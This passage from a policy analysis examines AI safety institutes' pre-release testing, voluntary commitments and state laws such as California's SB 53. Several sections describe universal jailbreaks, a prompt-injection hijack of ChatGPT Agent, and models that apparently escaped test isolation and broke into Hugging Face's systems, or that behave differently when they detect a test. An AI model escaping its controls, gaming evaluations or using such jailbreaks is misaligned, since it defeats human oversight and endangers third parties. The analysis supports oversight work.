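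INPO is usually considered a success, largely because of Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the operators' shared risk that a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Chemical companies faced much the same risk after Bhopal, but that did not make Responsible Care work.

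King and Lenox drew on Rees to explain the difference. There were fewer nuclear operators, and government regulation limited competition between them. They also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that the NRC could punish an operator who ignored INPO. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

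A powerful regulator cannot fully explain the difference, because the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX. INPO's inspectors were also more independent than Boeing's delegated staff, since they did not work for the plant they were judging, and they could find problems that the plant's managers had not reported.

In the nuclear industry, the standards' coverage, strictness and checking seem to have held up, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) provided consequences for falling short. Disclosure was weak because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant evaluations confidential. Confidentiality may have made operators more open with inspectors, but it left the public with little way to judge the plants or INPO. INPO reported to the NRC only twice, which might mean that peer pressure nearly always worked, or that INPO was reluctant to expose its members.

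This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat. All the operators belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, which probably caused some of the improvement.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

AI models change much faster than aircraft or power stations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a developer adjusts the model or the software around it. The Gujarat auditors' three visits a year would be far too few for such a product. The 737 MAX is a closer match, because a developer that adds a new ability to a model an institute has already tested creates the same problem as Boeing did when it put new software into an old design. The earlier approval may provide little evidence about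 the new risk.

Software is easier to recheck than river pollution, which washes away, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested. A second team could then repeat the work months later, though it would still need proof that the public used the same version. In Gujarat, auditors agreed their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day and switch them off afterwards. A developer that chooses which version and settings the testers see could similarly show them a safer system than the one the public uses.

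Having few frontier developers should make peer pressure easier, as it did among nuclear operators, but AI developers compete hard for customers and investors, so each has more reason than a nuclear operator to cut a costly test. Random assignment needs a pool of capable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would probably suit AI, although they also give the auditor and developer time to grow close.

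There are too few companies for researchers to repeat King and Lenox's comparison of members and non-members, so they would have to learn more from individual incidents, as the aviation investigators did.

Measurement is the hardest difference to overcome. Auditors and engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures, so a large, consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. But two competent teams can disagree about an AI model because one found a better way to draw out a dangerous ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators also tend to get limited access and days instead of weeks. A low score may therefore mean that the model is safe, that the testers ran out of time, or that they wanted to please the developer.

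This makes one part of the Gujarat reform, paying auditors for accuracy, hard to copy. It requires a second measurement that everyone trusts more than the first, and for many AI risks no such measurement exists yet. Random assignment and payment from a central fund don't require one, so governments could introduce both while the tests are still imperfect. Auditors might still make mistakes, but they would have no financial reason to favour the developer.

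## What do voluntary testing agreements let the institutes do?

AI safety institutes avoid the main problem of the Gujarat audits, because governments, not developers, pay their testers. But the plants in Gujarat had to submit an audit every year, whereas a developer can refuse to let an institute test its model. The institute therefore needs the developer's agreement on what it tests, with which tools and for how long.

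### How an institute gets access

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum of understanding provided for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The two sides would also research ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could stop supplying models without breaking the law.

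On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part.

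NIST's stated purpose for the agreements also changed. In its 2024 announcement it wrote about safety risks in general, and in 2026 about national security, international competition and "voluntary product improvements". The announcements may not fully reflect the agreements' terms, but the agreements probably now concentrate on fewer kinds of risk. That would weaken their coverage, though the government seems to have wanted the change more than the companies did.

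Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points out that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering clearing new models before release. The timing fits the theory that companies accept more voluntary testing when they expect a law, but it is weak evidence because the negotiations had probably begun before the reports appeared.

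CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The total appears to include tests of models already on the market. NIST did not list the models or say how long each evaluation took, so the evaluations could have been anything from thorough investigations to quick checks.

AISI has no firmer right to test. Rost (2026) noted in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access. Access can also change from one model to the next. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

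### Which version the testers receive

The version of a model that a developer plans to release usually refuses dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers may block some of what gets through. An institute that tested only this version would struggle to tell whether the model was unable to help with an attack or was just refusing to. Developers therefore often supply a second version they have trained to refuse less, or not at all.

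Before launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave both CAISI and AISI two versions of the model, one representative of the launch version and one that refused less often. CAISI's cybersecurity experts worked with the first and used the second when the first refused.

Testing safeguards takes more help from the company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave the institutes models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic also shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and its classifiers' scores for the attacks the testers tried, so the testers could see which attacks came close to succeeding and adjust them.

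According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also stopped its system from banning the accounts AISI used for attacks. Real attackers have none of these advantages, so they might find it harder to exploit a weakness that AISI found this way. But a small team has limited time to find weaknesses that thousands of people could later search for at leisure.

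Model versions without safeguards are risky to test. In an AISI cybersecurity test that began in July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of the exercise. After AISI reported this, OpenAI called for better monitoring, clear conditions for stopping a test and faster reporting of incidents. These precautions seem sensible, but they could give developers a reason to supply versions without safeguards less often.

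### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators, based on what they can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how much time they get. Each level includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Work with the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Question the model, read the reasoning it writes before answering, use versions without safety training or filters | Its standing instructions, the topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
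| 2: grey-box | Train the model further on the evaluators' own data, see how probable each piece of its output was | Detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3: white-box | Inspect and change the calculations inside the model | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

An invented example shows why the level of access matters. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 200 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Asking 3,000 times reduces that chance to 5%, but takes 15 times as long. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is from the model's output probabilities, without waiting for it to appear.

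Training the model further can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's inner workings, and researchers have used it on openly available models to find harmful behaviour that questioning missed. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model, one whose developer keeps those workings private.

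Developers have some good reasons for caution. Output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can limit most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and recording their activity. They judge level 2 to be feasible for developers today.

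The institutes' access does not match a single level. At Anthropic they saw classifier scores, which is level 2 access. But AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, short of the 20 days needed even for level 1. That figure comes from the EU's code of practice, which treats 20 days as enough for most evaluations. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions a minimum testing time for the American institute.

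In one to three weeks, evaluators can usually run the tests they already have, but they can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Longer testing causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators work. Even a short test can miss the final version. In April 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio spent one week testing GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology. The versions it tested differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to repeat its tests.

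Institutes can keep working with a company between launches. AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, across two product releases, with meetings about once a week, so the team already understood the system when a new version arrived. Even good access has limits, because models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently.

### What the institutes measure and who sees the results

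In their first joint test, the American and British institutes assessed an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They asked the model questions, set it tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists examine its work and tried to get past its safeguards. They also compared it with three other models, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI (since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI.

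The cybersecurity results show that a single score can settle little. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, the new model solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and the new model led by 36% to 29% on those at "apprentice" level. The institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error, and they called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

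The institutes gave Anthropic the results before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and published them four weeks later. The British institute withheld its biology findings, but the public otherwise got a good deal of detail in a technical report of more than 40 pages. In December the institutes published a second joint evaluation, of OpenAI's o1 model, which covered biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, but not safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The memoranda evidently did not commit the institutes to running the same tests each time.

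By 2026 much of the detail reached the public through system cards, the reports in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI summarised CAISI's findings in four short paragraphs. CAISI found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with an earlier model without refusals. Its experts saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave no CAISI scores that an outsider could check.

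OpenAI reported AISI's work more fully. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level cybersecurity tasks at least once in five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. AISI thought this result might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once inside, but noted that the simulation lacked many of the defences found in real networks.

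Developers also seem to credit AISI somewhat more often than the American institute. Anthropic credited both for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI credited both for GPT-5.5. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic credited AISI with tests on simulated networks, and OpenAI named AISI in its GPT-5.6 card that month. AISI appears in all four cards, and the American institute in at least two.

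Credits in system cards are a poor measure of how much each institute does. A model that a company never releases has no system card, and CAISI cannot publish what it learns in a classified test. Since CAISI's publications halted in June 2026, the public has depended even more on what the companies decide to report.

### What the tests changed

CAISI's best-documented discovery is a pair of security flaws it found in 2025 in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its users. The team first thought that other protections prevented attackers from exploiting the flaws. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks an AI agent through malicious instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent had access to and impersonated the user on other websites.

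OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, though apparently after the product's release. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked it after OpenAI had made it public, so CAISI might not have found the flaws under an agreement that ended at launch.

Anthropic's classifiers provide better evidence of earlier fixes. Both institutes tested them before and after the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched a weakness that had let false statements in a prompt get past the classifiers. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting a model to answer many requests it should refuse. In response, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to stop the whole class of attack. It did not say which of its examples came before a release and which came after.

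AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses while the two worked on biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers, and AISI attacked the new version. By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

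The results for later models were less reassuring. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given it for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from testing the final version, so nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it worked.

According to the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before launch, and OpenAI addressed the specific attacks AISI reported. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI says it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. This process makes the safeguards harder to beat, but it does not show that the model is safe.

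Most of this evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publicise. NIST credits CAISI's research with improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, but refers readers to the companies' accounts for the details. These accounts are still fairly persuasive, since a company gains little from inventing a serious flaw in its own product. They are less useful for estimating how many reported weaknesses a company did not fix.

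The kind of problem the institutes found also matters. An agent that strangers can hijack is bad for OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI could repair it in a day, so the company's interests matched the public's. The fixes reported so far are not good evidence of what a company would do about a dangerous ability that it could not remove without delaying the model for months while its competitors released theirs.

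### Who decides whether a result is good enough

In the first joint test, both institutes found that they could routinely get past the safeguards on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they received. Anthropic knew this before it released the model. Releasing it may have been reasonable, because other models had the same weakness and this one was not very good at hacking. But the institutes had only compared the model with others and had not set a level of safety it had to reach, so no result would have counted as a failure.

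Companies set such levels for themselves. OpenAI's safety framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" cybersecurity ability, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", the lower of the two. AISI supplied some of the measurements, but OpenAI defined the levels and decided which one the model had reached.

The same is true of the decision to launch, since neither institute can order a delay. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that outside testers' findings contribute to the company's launch decisions, which could mean they have a great deal of influence or very little. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model's behaviour that could block even internal use, but the test was OpenAI's own. Developers can evidently make a release depend on a test result, but the American and British agreements do not require this, as far as the governments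 and companies have described them.

Rost rated AISI as "failing" on the power to correct or stop an AI system, partly for this reason. That is one researcher's judgement, and it leaves out informal pressure, such as the warning an institute could give ministers if it found something alarming. Still, the 2025 accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic describe many fixes but no delayed launches.

Of the five features of a standard, the agreements help most with checking. Government specialists can examine models that outsiders could not otherwise see, without obviously compromising their independence, although the company still controls the version and timing. The agreements also secure some disclosure, since both the institute and the company learn the results, but nobody else is guaranteed to. The institutes have a real say over which risks they test, provided that the company hands over the model.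 The company still decides what level of safety is required and what happens if a model falls short.

This doesn't weaken a standard if the alternative is no outside testing. But it could weaken standards indirectly if legislators took the agreements as proof that they no longer needed a law, because companies would then lose a reason to accept strict testing.

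## Do companies keep the safety promises they write, and does enforcing them by law help?

The testing agreements leave decisions to developers, who have written some of them down in commitments to governments and in safety frameworks, their published plans for judging and limiting severe risks. In the United States these promises were mostly voluntary until January 2026, when a California law made some of them enforceable.

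### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

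Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. To earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, for example, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, which only Google and Inflection did.

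The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and audio so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
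| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Attack models to find their faults | 35% |
| Help meet society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the commitment to protect weights, which differ only because Palantir gets no points in one and full marks in the other. Both are lower than the average for any of the other seven commitments. Some companies had a good reason to score low, because they hardly develop models of their own, and a company that describes its security in detail may help thieves. But for every indicator on weights, at least one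 company published something.

The highest score, for marking content, is also misleading because half of the companies made no image or audio models and got full marks automatically. The other half still averaged 84%.

The American safety institute also affected the scores. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their 2024 agreements with the institute. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum where they could share information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the institute's parent agency, NIST. Wang and colleagues did not assume that the members shared any information about risks there.

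These scores measure what companies published, which may differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything about them. A company could also earn points for a claim nobody had checked. Wang and colleagues had neither a comparison group nor an independent measure, unlike King and Lenox in their study of the chemical industry.

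The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The high scorers may therefore have mostly promised what they were already doing, so it is hard to tell whether the commitments changed anything.

Vague wording made the scoring harder. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

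### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers and companies from other countries, such as Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, G42 and Zhipu. The eight commitments covered risk management, accountability and transparency. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

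This was easier to check than a promise to protect children, since anyone can see whether a document exists. Several signatories missed the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and published the finished framework in August 2025.

A company can also publish a framework on time and loosen it later. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause may be a realistic response to competition, but it makes OpenAI's safety requirements depend partly on the least careful frontier developer.

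Voluntary pledges have continued, most recently with the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in October 2026, while legislators have taken up the idea of a published framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Seoul commitments with American state laws and the EU's code of practice. It finds that they all include publishing a framework, assessing risks and reducing them, but differ on what to govern.

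### How California made companies' own promises binding

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked three academics to advise him on what to do instead. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their models under clear standards set by policymakers, and independent bodies would have ways to check their claims. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53.

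SB 53 applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It places the most duties on "large" developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, guard against it, respond to incidents and secure their models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law does not specify which standards or methods the framework must contain. But a company must follow the framework it writes.

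The framework must also cover models that only the company's own staff use. If the company changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build.

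Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Developers may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about how they are following their framework, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

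Legislators removed some of the bill's checks on companies before it became law. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030 and shown whether companies followed the rules that the bill still let them write for themselves. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed a power for the attorney general to make regulations. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

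### How negotiation changed New York's law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the state legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to match California's law more closely, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
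| Large developers | Over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
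| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | The new office and the attorney general |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks required by the New York and California laws identical. But New York requires companies to describe their measures "in detail", while California requires them to describe their "approach". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's new office can write rules, so this difference could start to matter. Developers will fund the office through a charge that the state divides among them.

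The office can also accept federal laws or guidance in place of New York's requirements for reporting incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If a federal body such as CAISI wrote suitable guidance, companies could satisfy a binding law by following a voluntary document.

The June 2025 version was much stricter. It banned companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the ban, so the law no longer requires any particular level of safety. But legislators kept the 72-hour deadline and the dedicated office, so New York's law is still stronger than California's on reporting and probably on enforcement.

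Technology companies lobbied against the bill while Hochul was deciding, but it is hard to say how much of the change they caused. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her objection was reasonable for the ban, since developers and officials could have argued for years over which risks were unreasonable, but legislators could have answered it by defining the term. The objection also does not explain why the penalties had to be reduced.

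### What California's first year showed

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during the company's own cybersecurity tests, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models. These tests were separate from the AISI test that went wrong that month. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for its tests but had not told them to attack Hugging Face, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

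California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories involve serious harm, such as injuries or major damage to property. The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

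The following month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), Constantin describes a proposal to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had already suffered the embarrassment of disclosing the break-in, so putting the same duty on its competitors would have suited the company, but the proposal would still widen the law's coverage.

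The state is also investigating. In late September, the California Department of Justice announced that the attorney general had served a subpoena on OpenAI over incidents involving its models (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The announcement refers to California laws in general, so the investigation may not depend on SB 53.

Another dispute tests the law's main idea more directly. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, then looked for the tiers in OpenAI's reports on its next three releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and found none. It accused OpenAI of breaking the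 law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said the new document explained how its existing practices matched legal requirements. But the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess loss of control, the problem that had just appeared in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, which would answer the charge that it ignored its framework but probably not the charge that it left required results out of its reports.

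The Midas Project made its accusation by comparing two sets of public documents, which it could do only because OpenAI had published a specific promise. Outsiders can't check most promises this way. If a company states in its framework that few employees can access its model weights, for example, outsiders can't easily tell whether that is true. Companies had also published less about weight security than about any of their other White House commitments.

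The most thorough assessment of California's SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer and colleagues, which the Carnegie Endowment published on 10 November. They note that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. They call the law "a critical first step" and argue that California still needs to strengthen how it evaluates models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

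They also list decisions California still has to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. These decisions could change how strict SB 53 is without changing its text, much like the annex in the invented example at the start.

Several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify* and earlier proposed private governance for frontier AI, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen is at the state office that receives the incident reports. Such moves are a risk according to capture theory, but the office also needs people who understand the law.

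SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence for better rules, but there is little public evidence yet. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing yearly summaries of incidents until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Before then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that the weakness of SB 53 is that companies only have to follow their own rules, and it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less.

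Suppose a developer is deciding whether to write in its framework, "We will give a government institute 20 business days to test every frontier model before release," or, "We will consider outside testing where appropriate." It releases four models a year. For each release, it thinks there is a 30% chance that competition will tempt it to cut the testing short, and a 50% chance that the state would find out if it did.

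The expected fines are 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $600,000 a year, with the specific sentence and practically zero with the vague one. So SB 53 can make an institute's voluntary test binding, but it also gives the developer a reason not to write the test down.

At current penalties the effect is probably small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Raising the maximum fine to $50 million would raise the expected cost in the example to $30 million a year. A company that had made the specific promise would then try much harder to keep it, but fewer companies would make it. To get companies both to commit to something specific and to comply, the state would also have to require a minimum, such as a set number of days of outside testing, and fine companies that fell below it.

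Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) similarly argues that disclosure changes conduct only when combined with enforcement and performance standards, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's accusation fits that prediction fairly well. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

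Defenders of the approach reply that nobody knows enough to write good minimum requirements yet. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* sees it as a way to make years of voluntary promises enforceable by the state while building the evidence for later regulation. OpenAI also favours agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening the rules as models improve.

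Companies can still choose a low standard, but having to publish their frameworks puts some pressure on them to promise more. If one developer promises 20 days of outside testing and a rival promises only to consider it, customers, journalists and legislators can see the difference. A company that weakens its framework has to say so and explain why. The ban on misleading statements also makes it risky for a company to boast about safety in public while promising very little in its framework.

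Standards can rise this way only if somebody turns the better promises into requirements, and there are some signs of this. New York shortened the time for reporting incidents. In mid-2026 Illinois enacted a similar law that also requires independent audits, which advocates had failed to get into either earlier law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But legislators were already considering audits before SB 53 passed, so the idea did not come from its disclosures. OpenAI's request to widen SB 53 followed an incident that the law had not required it to report.

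The process could also stop early. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis of a national standard, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some state laws. If Congress made California's version the national standard and barred states from going further, Illinois would lose its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so if states remain free to add requirements, the strictest ones could spread without Congress.

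## What does the record of the US institute show?

If Congress replaced the state laws with a national standard, CAISI, the American institute, would probably do much of the technical work. It has tested frontier models since 2024, under two presidents. Officials have since changed its purpose, its leaders and what it may publish. In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, apparently with little regard for the institute's findings.

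### An office without a law behind it

The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST in November 2023. NIST does not regulate anyone, so companies had less reason to fear the institute, and NIST's reputation for careful measurement made its tests easier to trust. But no statute established or protected the institute. It depended on executive decisions, which the next administration could reverse.

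President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed that October, had also told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, but it now depended on its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier companies.

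Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. News reports that month described plans to dismiss about 500 recent hires across NIST. The plans threatened the institute more than most offices because it was little more than a year old. Fewer people were reportedly dismissed than planned.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd, because the institute's standards were voluntary. He may have worried that they would eventually become law, as voluntary standards sometimes do.

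Lutnick kept the testing but narrowed its purpose. According to NIST, the institute's current mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This wording could exclude loss of human control, which is harder to demonstrate in advance.

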